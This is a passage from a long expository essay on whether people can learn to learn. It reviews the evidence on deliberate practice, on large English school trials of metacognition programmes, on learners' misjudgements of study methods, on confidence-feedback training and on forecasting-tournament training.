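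Ericsson and Harwell replied that most of these studies had not measured deliberate practice. Some counted the hours nursing students spent in lectures. Another result combined several activities, including watching sport on television, which the less accomplished athletes had done nearly twice as much as the better ones. After removing studies that failed their criteria, Ericsson and Harwell found that practice explained 29% of the variance, or 61% after they corrected for measurement error. *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* similarly criticizes the analysis for including ordinary students and middle-aged runners in a debate about experts.

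The objection is fair for the lectures and the television, but less convincing as a defence of the original theory, because Ericsson's definition kept changing. Hambrick and colleagues show that he required a teacher to design the practice in only some of his papers. In an earlier commentary he had rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several of his own that he had previously cited as support. The Cleveland study avoids this dispute by using the same measure as the Berlin one, hours spent practising alone. Teacher-designed practice, which Macnamara and Maitra asked about separately, explained slightly less of the variance, 23%.

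Much of the remaining gap comes from the correction for measurement error. People misremember how much they practised, which weakens the measured correlation between practice and performance, so researchers adjust it upwards. Ericsson and Harwell assume that the practice estimates have a reliability of only 0.6, on a scale where 1 means no random error. Macnamara and colleagues calculate in their 2014 paper that if the practice estimates and performance measures both have a reliability of 0.8, practice explains 19% of the variance overall and 41% in games. Assuming a lower reliability increases the correction, but it also makes the hours in the Berlin study harder to trust. In the 2014 analysis, practice explained 20% of the variance when researchers interviewed people about their past and only 5% when they used logs kept at the time.

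People differ greatly in how much practice they need. Members of the Buenos Aires chess club reported practicing for about 3,000 to 23,600 hours before becoming masters, though Ericsson and Harwell suspect that some of those hours were casual study, which would exaggerate the range. Starting age may also matter, since chess players who started younger had higher ratings even after researchers controlled for practice. Working-memory capacity may matter too. It predicted how well pianists played unfamiliar music at sight, and did so as strongly for those with thousands of hours of practice as for beginners. Practice evidently does not remove the influence of abilities such as working memory, which the drills failed to raise.

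### Slow and noisy feedback

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed in 2009 on when to trust it. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, and the expert must have had a long time to learn it, with prompt, clear feedback. Chess meets both conditions, but long-range political prediction meets neither, which is one reason forecasting courses rely on keeping score.

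The 2014 meta-analysis gives some support to the condition about regularity. Macnamara and colleagues predicted that practice would explain more of the variance in performance in activities where less can change while the performer plans and acts. Practice explained 24% of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency. These groups also differ in other ways, including how easily researchers can measure performance, so predictability may not fully explain the pattern.

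Noise can make it hard to recognize a better method. Suppose a new surgical technique raises the success rate of an operation from 90% to 92%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by conventional statistical standards, a surgeon would need to perform about 3,200 operations with each technique. If each result took a year to become clear, the surgeon would also have to remember what they had done differently. By contrast, a violinist hears a wrong note immediately and can test a new fingering twenty times in ten minutes.

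### Whether experts learn new fields faster

If years of practice also teach people how to practise, an expert should learn a second field faster than a beginner would. There is little direct evidence either way. Ericsson and colleagues report that experts who are very fast in their own field have ordinary reaction times on general tests and ordinary memory for material from outside the field. But these tests measure performance, not the speed of learning. SF's session with letters also measured only performance. He had no codes for letters, so his span was bound to drop on the first day. He might still have improved faster than a novice over the next 200 hours, because he already knew that he needed codes and a plan for storing them.

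There are some reasons to expect such an advantage. Exceptional memory in different people seems to rest on a small set of general methods, and the runner who learned SF's system from the experimenters progressed faster than SF had. Performers also get better at judging their own playing as they advance. Ericsson and Harwell cite a survey of several thousand musicians aged 6 to 19 in which the better players used more effective practice strategies, but the survey can't show whether the strategies made them better or came with experience.

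Good practice habits probably give at most a modest advantage in an unrelated field. A violinist who took up chess would know how to isolate a weakness and work on it, but could not at first tell a weak move from a strong one. Ericsson and colleagues cite an estimate that a chess master's knowledge of the game is about as large as an adult's vocabulary in their native language. The violinist would have to learn nearly all of it.

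## Teaching pupils to plan, check and evaluate their own learning

Most experts pick up their practice habits within one field, usually from a teacher. Schools can also teach such habits directly, by showing pupils how to plan a piece of work, check their progress and judge afterwards what to change. If pupils then study more effectively in every subject, the lessons have improved how they learn as well as a particular skill. This is the most direct test of whether people can learn to learn, and researchers in England have run it with more than 20,000 pupils across four large trials.

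### What the lessons contain

The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials of teaching methods, recommends seven steps for teaching a strategy in its guide for teachers, *Metacognition and Self-Regulated Learning*. The teacher reminds pupils of what they already know, explains the strategy, demonstrates it and checks that they have understood it. Pupils then practise with help, practise alone, and finally discuss how well the strategy worked.

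Teachers demonstrate a strategy by thinking aloud. A PE teacher doing a forward roll might say that she is tucking in her chin to protect her neck and will correct herself if she starts rolling onto her head. A mathematics teacher might work through adding two fractions, make a deliberate mistake and explain how to spot it. Pupils then finish a partly completed sum, and later do one without help.

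Pupils also learn questions to ask themselves at each stage. Before drawing a self-portrait, a pupil asks whether they have drawn one before and how it turned out. While drawing, they ask whether the features are in proportion, and afterwards whether the guide lines helped and what they would do differently. The teacher asks these questions at first and gradually stops, so that pupils learn to ask them unprompted. Help that is too specific may discourage pupils from thinking for themselves. Beginners may be unable to describe their thinking during a hard task because it takes all their attention, so they may need to reflect afterwards.

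None of this replaces knowledge of the subject. A pupil who asks whether a nose is in proportion needs to know roughly what the right proportions are, so the guide advises schools to teach planning and checking within ordinary subjects.

### The favourable evidence

The Education Endowment Foundation's *Metacognition and self-regulation*, last updated in May 2025, summarises 355 studies and estimates that teaching pupils to plan, check and evaluate their own learning adds eight months' progress over a year. The charity converts effect sizes into months so that teachers can compare them. Its reports count an effect of 0.30 standard deviations as four months and one of 0.05 as one month.

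The Education Endowment Foundation's *Metacognition and Self-Regulated Learning* (2025) groups 297 studies from the same collection by the kind of strategy they taught. The average effect was 0.68 for reading comprehension, 0.73 for problem solving, 0.76 for critical thinking and argument, and 0.86 for memory techniques. These effects on school attainment are very large for education, whereas the working-memory drills had almost no effect outside memory tasks. Earlier reviews also supported this kind of teaching. Dignath and Büttner's 2008 meta-analysis linked metacognition with attainment, and *Effectiveness of learning strategy instruction on academic performance* (Donker, Van der Werf and colleagues, 2014) compared 95 programmes from 58 studies to find out which strategies helped most.

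The averages probably overstate what an ordinary school would gain. The Education Endowment Foundation lowered its rating of the strength of the evidence because many of the studies had no independent evaluator, and people connected with a programme typically report larger effects. More than half of the 297 studies reported no training for teachers, usually because researchers or a computer delivered the programme or the report gave no details.

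Who does the teaching may matter a good deal. Teaching reading strategies is highly effective when researchers tutor small groups, but it was unclear whether a teacher alone with a whole class could match this, as Okkinga, van Steensel and colleagues note in *Effectiveness of reading-strategy interventions in whole classrooms* (2018). Class size itself is probably not the obstacle, since the 2025 analysis found larger effects for whole classes than for pupils taught individually.

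### Four programmes in large trials

The same charity has paid for independent trials of several such programmes. Evaluators randomly assign schools to adopt a programme or carry on as usual, then compare the pupils' results. Four programmes have had both a small first trial and a much larger one.

*Let's Think Secondary Science* (Hanley, Böhnke and colleagues, 2016) tested a shortened version of Cognitive Acceleration, a programme that Adey and Shayer developed in the 1980s to improve pupils' reasoning through science. In one lesson, pupils sort cards of birds by size and find no obvious line between large and small. They choose a better characteristic, then check whether a new card, showing a hummingbird, fits their system. At the end, the teacher asks them to reflect on their reasoning and apply it elsewhere. Teachers were supposed to replace some of their usual science lessons with 19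 of these over two years, starting when pupils were 11. The trial involved 53 schools and more than 8,000 pupils.

ReflectED is a course of 28 weekly half-hour lessons in setting goals, assessing progress and recognising one's own strengths and difficulties. Pupils also record short reflections on their work. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ReflectED Metacognition* describes a first trial with 1,858 pupils in 30 schools. *ReflectED*, by Gascoine, Tracey and colleagues (2022), describes a later trial in 112 schools, which compared about 4,150 pupils on the national tests taken at the end of primary school.

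In Philosophy for Children, pupils discuss ideas such as truth, fairness or bullying, and practise asking questions and giving reasons. The first trial involved 3,159 pupils in 48 schools (Camden, *EEF defends philosophy report*), and critics publicly attacked its methods. The second involved 3,601 pupils in 198 schools (Daily Nous, *Philosophy for Kids Is not Math for Kids or Reading for Kids*, 2021).

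IPEELL teaches pupils to plan, draft, edit and revise their writing, often about a memorable experience such as a school trip. The name is a writing checklist: introduction, point, explain, ending, links and language. The University of York reports that the first trial randomised 23 primary schools in West Yorkshire. The second trial covered 84 schools and 5,444 pupils, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *IPEELL*.

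| Programme | Result of the first trial | Result of the larger trial |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Think (first trial of the original Cognitive Acceleration) | Better reasoning, no immediate gain in science | Science −0.02 |
| ReflectED | Maths 0.30, reading −0.15 | Maths −0.05, reading 0.01 |
| Philosophy for Children | Two months' extra progress in maths and reading | No effect on maths or reading |
| IPEELL | Writing 0.76 | Writing 0.11 after two years |

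The fall was steepest for IPEELL. The newspaper Schools Week reported that the programme's first result was the largest the charity had ever seen in one of its projects. In the larger trial, the gain of 0.11 was not statistically significant, and pupils who had followed the programme for only one year did slightly worse than the comparison group on a different writing test.

These results are fairly typical of large education trials. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) examined 141 trials with about 1.2 million pupils and found an average effect of 0.06. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen pupil who had the programme has a 51.7% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen pupil who did not, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*. For an effect of 0.76, the chance would be about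 70%.

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis also found that most of these trials were imprecise. The trials' 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, were 0.30 wide on average, so a typical trial cannot show whether a programme is useful. The Let's Think trial was much more precise, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.04, although 26% of pupils did not complete all the tests. Its result is good evidence that the programme, as schools delivered it, produced no sizeable immediate gain in science.

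Pupils may have gained something from the lessons even if the result was near zero, because the lessons took time from something else. Let's Think replaced up to 19 hours of ordinary science teaching, and its pupils did about as well in science as other pupils. Perhaps better reasoning made up for the lost teaching, or perhaps losing 19 hours over two years makes little difference. In either case, pupils did not learn enough about learning to do better in science than the others.

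### Why the effects shrink

Some of the gap between the syntheses and the large trials probably comes from the tests. Adey and Shayer based both their lessons and their reasoning tests on Jean Piaget's theory of how children's thinking develops, which gave pupils who had taken the lessons an advantage on the tests. Hanley and colleagues also wanted to measure reasoning but found no suitable test. The publisher of a commercial one told them that it was not designed to detect the kind of change the programme might produce. Their trial therefore leaves open whether the lessons improved reasoning without improving science marks.

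The choice of test can't explain what happened to IPEELL, because its first trial used a general writing test that pupils sat under exam conditions.

Luck is a better explanation for some of the losses between first and second trials. The 95% confidence interval for ReflectED's first result in maths ran from −0.04 to 0.63, so the programme might have had no effect. Funders tend to repeat the trials with the best results, and some of those results are good by chance. Suppose ten programmes all have a true effect of 0.06, and each gets a first trial as imprecise as ReflectED's. The best of the ten results will average about 0.32, close to ReflectED's result. If the funder then repeats the winning programme in a large trial, the result will average 0.06, even though the programme has not changed.

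Luck on that scale would almost never produce an effect of 0.76, so IPEELL probably lost some of its effect for other reasons. The first trial included only pupils with low attainment, while the second averaged its result over all pupils. In the second trial, low-attaining pupils who used the programme for two years did benefit, but less than the pupils in the first trial. The training had also changed. The programme's developers trained the teachers in the first trial, but the trainers in the second had never seen IPEELL used in a classroom.

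A science programme called Thinking, Doing, Talking Science had similar trouble. Science Oxford's *Thinking, Doing, Talking Science trial results published* reports three months' extra progress in the first trial and none on average in the second, which involved 205 schools. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Thinking, Doing, Talking Science*, the second trial's trainers were new to the job, and teachers got four days of training rather than five.

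Many schools also delivered only part of their programme. A quarter of the teachers who answered a survey about Let's Think had taught six or fewer of the 19 lessons, although colleagues may have taught some of the others. In the larger trial of Philosophy for Children, 35 of the 75 schools assigned to the programme fell short of the expected level of delivery after two years, and six of these had not used it at all, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*. For ReflectED, only 7 of 51 schools both sent someone to all five training events and reported that pupils completed an average of two reflections a week.

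The ReflectED figures allow a rough check on how much poor delivery could explain. Of the 44 schools that reported how many reflections their pupils completed, half said at least two a week. If the programme had produced an effect of 0.30 in those schools and none in the others, the overall effect on maths would have been about 0.15, well above the top of the confidence interval, 0.09. If it had worked only in the seven schools that also attended all the training, which had about a tenth of the pupils, the overall effect would have been 0.03, too small for the trial to detect. Poor delivery can therefore explain the result only if the programme works solely in schools that do nearly everything its designers ask. Such a programme would be hard to spread, because each new school has to learn it from trainers who may barely know it themselves.

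Gascoine and colleagues also found that comparison schools were already teaching pupils to reflect on their learning. This would reduce the measured benefit of ReflectED, but it is unlikely to explain why the benefit fell after the first trial, because most schools in that trial were doing the same.

It may matter whether a programme teaches a strategy for one subject or general habits of thought. IPEELL was the only one of the four to concentrate on a single school task, and the only one whose main result in the larger trial amounted to at least a month's extra progress. After two years, its pupils had made less progress than others in reading, spelling and maths, possibly because writing took time from those subjects. The gain looks like near transfer at best, but it may be luck, and four programmes are too few to settle whether the type of teaching matters. The 2025 analysis also draws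 no firm conclusion about how much the topic matters. Of its 297 studies, 256 tested strategies taught through a particular topic, which left few general courses for comparison.

### Knowing a strategy and using it

A pupil who has learned a strategy may still not use it. Checking an answer takes effort, and a child who wants to finish quickly has little reason to do it. The charity's guide treats willingness to use a strategy as a separate requirement from knowing it, and says many pupils will not develop all the strategies they need unless someone teaches them. Pupils who do check their work can also misjudge it, and planning more carefully may then only lead them to spend time on the wrong thing.

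The ReflectED results would fit this explanation. Teachers said that pupils had become better at talking about how they learned, but the pupils' test scores did not improve, and neither did their answers to a questionnaire about their own metacognition (an effect of −0.04). The questionnaire recorded what pupils said about their habits, which may differ from what they do when stuck on a problem. The evaluators had planned to analyse the reflections that pupils recorded but could not obtain them, so the trial can't show whether pupils failed to learn the strategies or learned them but did not use them.

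Philosophy for Children produced a similar contrast. Of the teachers who used it, 93% thought their pupils had become better at expressing their views clearly, but the pupils' own survey answers did not differ significantly from those of the comparison group. The survey had only two questions on these skills, one about explaining ideas and one about working with people who disagree, so it could have missed a real change. The teachers also knew which pupils had taken part and had put two years of work into the programme, so they had reason to expect an improvement.

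Researchers could resolve some of this by watching what pupils do when nobody prompts them. Of the 297 studies in the 2025 analysis, 59 looked at whether pupils applied what they had learned, but the analysis pooled only effects on attainment.

### Whether learning keeps getting faster

These trials and syntheses measured how much pupils had learned by a certain date. None measured compounding, which would mean that pupils' rate of learning kept rising. Suppose that ordinary pupils gain 10 points a term. Pupils taught to plan and check their work might gain one extra point in the first term and then learn at the ordinary rate, or they might gain 11 points every term. If their learning compounded, they might gain 11 points in the first term and then 10% more each term than in the one before.

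| Effect of the lessons | Lead after one term | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extra point, then ordinary learning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning that stays 10% faster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Learning that speeds up by 10% a term | 1 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 11.1 |

A test at the end of the first term would give the same result in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to keep testing both groups as they learned new material, for long enough to see the shape of the curve. Few studies in this field test pupils again after the teaching ends. *Long-Term Effects of Metacognitive Strategy Instruction on Student Academic Performance* (de Boer, Donker and colleagues, 2018) pooled research on longer-term effects, which can show whether a gain lasts. A lead that had grown by a follow-up test would suggest that pupils were learning faster, but not that they were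 still speeding up.

The nearest thing to evidence of compounding comes from the original Cognitive Acceleration programme. Adey and Shayer found that its pupils had no advantage in science when the lessons ended, but later did better than the comparison group in science, maths and English at GCSE, the national exams taken in England at 16. The lead appeared years later and included subjects the programme never taught, as we would expect if the pupils had become better learners.

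Hanley and colleagues give several reasons for caution. The study had only 24 classes in nine schools, and its analysis left out two schools that dropped out or failed to carry out the programme. If the classes using the programme in those schools had done badly, leaving them out would have made the programme look more effective than it was. Shayer reported similar gains in 2000 from a comparison of 11 schools that used the programme with 16 that did not, but the basis for choosing the schools is unclear. Hanley and colleagues suggested looking at the GCSE results of the pupils in the Let's Think trial. This would be a much better test of whether the delayed gains are real, because the trial used random assignment and had several thousand pupils, but one more set of exam results could not show whether the pupils' learning was still accelerating.

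## Learners' errors about what they have learned

Pupils who misjudge how well their study is going may drop a method that works and keep one that doesn't. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) reviewed the research on how people judge their own learning and concluded that intuition is an unreliable guide to managing it. People are fairly good at telling which facts they will remember, but much worse at telling which way of studying has taught them more.

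### Measuring judgements of learning

A judgement of learning is a person's prediction of how well they will remember something later. In a typical experiment, people study a list of words, estimate their chance of remembering each one, and later write down all the words they can recall. Researchers then compare the estimates with the results to measure calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy overall. Resolution is how well their confidence distinguishes the words they recall from the words they don't.

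Suppose two students each study ten words and later recall five. The first gave every word a 50% chance of being recalled. Her calibration is perfect, but her estimates don't help her choose which words to study again. The second gave 90% to the five words he went on to recall and 80% to the five he forgot. He was overconfident, since his estimates implied he would recall 8.5 words, but his resolution is perfect. If he restudied the five words he rated lowest, he would be studying the five he forgot.

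A common measure of resolution is the gamma correlation. Researchers pair each recalled word with each forgotten word, then count the pairs in which the recalled word had the higher estimate (*C*) and those in which it had the lower (*D*). Gamma is (*C* − *D*)/(*C* + *D*). The second student scores 1, and someone whose estimates were unrelated to what they remembered would score about 0.

By these measures people do reasonably well. In one of the four experiments in *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* (Navarro-Báez, Bröder and Undorf, 2026), 121 students studied three lists of words. They overestimated their recall by about 7 percentage points on the first list, but their average error was close to zero on the second and third. Their resolution was better than chance on every list. But a student can have good calibration and resolution without knowing whether another way of studying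 would have worked better.

### Better methods that felt worse

In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) compared rereading with self-testing. They gave 180 students four periods to learn a passage of about 260 words on the sun or sea otters. Some students read it in all four periods. Others had one or three of the readings replaced by tests, in which they wrote down whatever they could remember and got no feedback. All then rated how well they would remember the passage in a week, from 1 (not very well) to 7 (very well). Half took a final test five minutes later, and the other half took it after a week.

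| Four learning periods | Average times read | Predicted memory | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of reading | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Three of reading, one test | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| One of reading, three tests | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

The students who only reread were the most confident that they would remember the material a week later, but they remembered the least. Their confidence had some basis, because rereading worked better for the first five minutes. A student who compared the two methods with a quiz right after studying would therefore have picked the wrong one, even if they marked the quiz accurately.

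Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, tested whether people learn a painter's style better by seeing the painter's works in a row or mixed with other painters' works. They showed 120 students six landscapes by each of 12 artists, for three seconds each. Six of the artists' works appeared in blocks, one artist at a time, and the other six artists' works were mixed together. The students then tried to identify who had painted new works by the same artists. Kornell and Bjork had expected blocks to work better because they make it easier to notice what one artist's paintings have in common. But in the first round of the test, students identified 61% of the new paintings by the mixed artists and 35% of those by the blocked artists. Mixing may help because it puts different artists side by side, and the test depends on telling them apart.

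After the test, the researchers asked the students which arrangement had helped them more. Although 78% had done better with mixing, 78% said that blocking had been as good or better, so more than half must have misjudged their own results. In a second experiment, 80 students only had to say whether each new painting was by an artist whose work they had already seen. They again did better with mixing, but of the 72 who thought one arrangement had been better, 64 chose blocking.

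The students had just taken a test that could have corrected them, with feedback after each answer on whether they were right. But they could not easily connect their results to the methods. When the researchers asked 28 of them how each artist's work had been presented, their answers for the blocked artists were no better than chance.

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, found a similar error in ordinary university teaching. They randomly divided 149 students in introductory physics courses at Harvard into two groups. In the first class, on static equilibrium, one group listened to a polished lecture in which the instructor solved the problems, while the other group tried each problem in small teams before the instructor gave the same solution. The groups swapped methods for the second class, on fluids. Both groups got the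 same slides and handouts, and the person who wrote the tests had not seen the course materials.

At the end of each class, the students rated how much they had learned and then took a 12-question test. Students in the active classes scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those in the lectures but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Students also rated the teaching in the lectures more highly and were more likely to want all their physics classes taught as lectures. Because the test came right after class, the experiment did not measure how much either group remembered later.

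Students don't always misjudge active teaching like this. In a randomised trial with a similar design, *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. They already had degrees and a year of medical school behind them, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. In the Harvard study, students who knew more physics beforehand judged their learning somewhat more accurately, which gives this explanation some support. A survey of many courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, is consistent with the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group work, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little group work.

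### Why ease misleads

People can't directly observe how much they are learning, so they have to infer it from cues such as how easy the material is to take in. A fourth reading is smoother than the first, five paintings by one artist soon look familiar, and a good lecture is easy to follow. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) proposes that learners also take the effort a method demands as a sign that it isn't working. In all three experiments, the better method was the harder one. Trying to recall a passage is harder than rereading it, but it is also practice at what the final test requires.

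The best evidence for this explanation comes from experiments that change how easy something feels without changing how much people learn. Deslauriers and colleagues cite one in which students watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who either spoke fluently or avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Those who saw the fluent version expected to remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount. People also expect to remember words better when they are in large type, though the size makes little or no difference to what they recall.

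The evidence from the Harvard classes themselves is weaker. Students who agreed that the instructor was "effective at teaching" felt they had learned more, and once the researchers took this rating into account, the type of class no longer made a difference to how much students felt they had learned. Follow-up interviews suggested that students understood the phrase to mean clear, organised and smooth. But it is close enough to "I learned a lot" that students would probably answer both questions similarly whatever the cause. In the interviews, 15 of the 17 students asked directly about the classes found the active ones disjointed.

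Errors of this kind do more damage than random ones. In the earlier example of changes that add or remove a point, random verdicts gained the learner nothing, but with a verifier that was right only a quarter of the time, the learner would lose a quarter of a point per change. A student who always prefers the easier method could lose ground in the same way whenever the harder one teaches more. The three experiments can't show how often that happens, and ease must often be a sound guide, because people usually remember the words they expect to remember.

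### Training confidence judgements

People who learned to judge their own performance more accurately might choose better study methods in every subject. Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, tried to train this ability directly. On each trial, people saw two images, chose the one with brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They did 270 trials in each of eight sessions, and the computer adjusted the difficulty so that everyone got about 75% right. One group of 29 people earned points for confidence that matched their accuracy, while an active control group of 32 earned points for the difficulty they reached.

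The scoring rule treated the four ratings as 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% chances of being right. The score for each answer was 1 minus the squared difference between that chance and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

| Confidence rating | Score if right | Score if wrong | Average if used on every trial, with 75% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
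| 3 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

Someone who rated every right answer 4 and every wrong answer 1 would score 1. But a score can also improve through better calibration alone. A person who rated every answer 2 could raise their average from 0.64 to 0.81 by rating every answer 3 instead (last column), with no idea which answers were right.

The trained group's scores rose and the control group's fell. The gain extended to a kind of image the trainees had not practised on and to a memory task, in which they chose which of two words or shapes they had seen before. Working-memory drills had not produced such wide transfer. Carpenter and colleagues then separated average confidence from resolution, which is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and adjusted resolution for performance on the task itself. Both had increased on the brightness task. On the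 memory task, the researchers could not tell from the data whether either one had improved on its own.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, doubted that eight sessions of training had caused the change. They reanalysed the data and found that resolution had risen abruptly between the initial test and the first training session. From that session onwards, the trained group improved no more than the control group. That was also when people began to earn points and the meaning of the confidence scale shifted. In the initial test, someone who was guessing would naturally choose 1, the lowest confidence. Under the scoring rule, a 1 meant that they were certain they were wrong, so someone who was guessing now had to choose a higher number.

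Rouy and colleagues repeated the training with points from the start and a scale that ran from 50% to 100% throughout. Resolution did not improve, and the data were about six times as likely if the training had no effect as if it had one. But the replication was small. Of the 69 people who completed the first session, only 18 remained after dropouts and exclusions, and Rouy and colleagues compared them with the original study's control group. They had decided in advance to stop once the evidence was this strong, but 18 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

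A larger pair of experiments, reported in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, supports the same conclusion. About half of the 518 adults tested got feedback after every answer, which reduced bias but did not make them better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In *A low-dimensional approximation of optimal confidence*, misleading feedback on one task shifted people's confidence on a different task without changing their accuracy. A general level of confidence can evidently spread between tasks, which may account for much of what Carpenter and colleagues observed.

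Zhai, Yang and colleagues report more optimistic results in *Impact of Cognitive Training on Metacognitive Abilities*. They pooled 46 articles with 5,618 participants and found an average effect of 0.62 on resolution adjusted for task performance and 0.33 without the adjustment. But they included trials without random assignment and programmes as different as mindfulness and reading lessons, so their averages are weaker evidence about confidence feedback than the experiments that tested it directly.

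Feedback has also failed to correct the errors people make when material feels easy to learn. Navarro-Báez and colleagues showed students a table of every word they had studied, with its type size, how many times it had appeared, their prediction about recalling it and whether they did. In two of the experiments, the researchers also explained in writing why large words feel easier to learn. Most students understood that they remembered words better after seeing them twice, and many accepted that size made no difference. Yet even these students made much the same errors afterwards as those who got no feedback. One experiment found a partial improvement, but a repeat of that experiment did not. Practice helped more than explanation, since the influence of type size on predictions shrank over the three lists in three of the four experiments, with or without feedback.

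### Whether better monitoring improves learning

People who monitor themselves well tend to learn more. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, measured how well 65 people's confidence tracked their accuracy. In a separate session, the same people tried to learn which cues predicted the right answer, without being told when they were right. Those whose confidence tracked their accuracy better learned more about the cues. This is consistent with the idea that confidence can replace a teacher's feedback, but the study did not train anyone to monitor themselves better, so some other ability could explain both results.

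Training studies have found little sign of such a benefit. In the experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, people given feedback on their confidence improved no more at judging brightness than people given feedback on the task itself, and if anything improved less. However, they could not use their better judgement of their own performance to guide their practice, because the computer decided what they practised.

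Even brief training can help when people have a decision to make. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, people predicted their accuracy on five practice trials of a memory task and then saw how they had done. Afterwards they were less biased about their own memory and made better choices about when to rely on reminders, which improves performance without improving memory. An earlier study, *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, had given unclear results. The newer experiment's comparison group made no predictions, so predicting alone, without feedback, may have produced the improvement.

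No experiment has yet trained people's judgement, let them choose how to study something new, and tested them weeks later. Until someone shows that this works, it is probably safer for learners to rely on test results than to try to improve their intuition. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam so that students can see how much they are learning. To compare two study methods, students would also need to wait some days before the test, because rereading gives better scores after five minutes. They would also need to record which method they used for which material. Otherwise they could make the same mistake as the students who took a test on the paintings and still preferred the method that had worked less well for them.

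## Training people to forecast and to resist bias

Forecasting tournaments produce a record of accuracy that most learners lack. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) describes them as competitions on a level playing field that reveal who estimates probabilities more accurately. Forecasters commit to a probability and are scored once the outcome is clear. Researchers can therefore give a short course to a random half of them and test whether it helps them predict real events months later. The training improves their accuracy modestly.

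### The tournament and its scoring rule

The best-known experiment of this kind began in September 2011. IARPA, a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, had five university groups compete to predict events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree, who gave a probability for each event and could revise it as often as they liked. The project paid them the same regardless of accuracy, but showed them their scores alongside the leaders'.

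*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) explains how the project calculated these scores. The Brier score is the sum of the squared gaps between the forecast for each outcome and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). If someone says an event is 90% likely and it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02. If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 2. The project averaged each person's scores over days and questions.

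Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 2 | 0.60 |

In general, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the average score is 2(*q* − *p*)² + 2*p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so people do best by reporting what they believe.

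Only an average over many questions can show which group forecasts better, because a score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. One question was whether there would be a lethal clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, roughly how often a four-month period had included such a clash, and lowered their estimates as the months passed. Then, on 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average score of 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

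### What 45 minutes of training did

In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to no training, training in imagining scenarios, or training in probability. Each course took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to start by asking how often the event had occurred in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and experts, and warned them about overconfidence and other common errors.

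Mellers and colleagues found that both courses improved accuracy and that the probability course worked better. They kept only that course in the second year. The table gives average Brier scores from that year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Forecasters | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
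| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters (elite teams) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The project ran the comparison for four years, with new questions each year. Probability-trained forecasters had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than untrained forecasters in successive years, or effect sizes of about 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 relative to the spread among forecasters. The benefit lasted through tournament seasons of eight to ten months. But the project revised the course and offered it again each year, so the results show that training worked repeatedly without showing that the benefit of a single session lasts four years.

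The untrained forecasters got no other activity in place of the training, so the trained ones may have tried harder because they expected to do well. Extra effort probably doesn't explain much of the gain. In the fourth year, trained forecasters spent no more time on the task than the others (3.7 hours a week against 4.1, not a significant difference). In the first two years, the benefit remained after Mellers and colleagues controlled for when people made their forecasts and how often they updated them.

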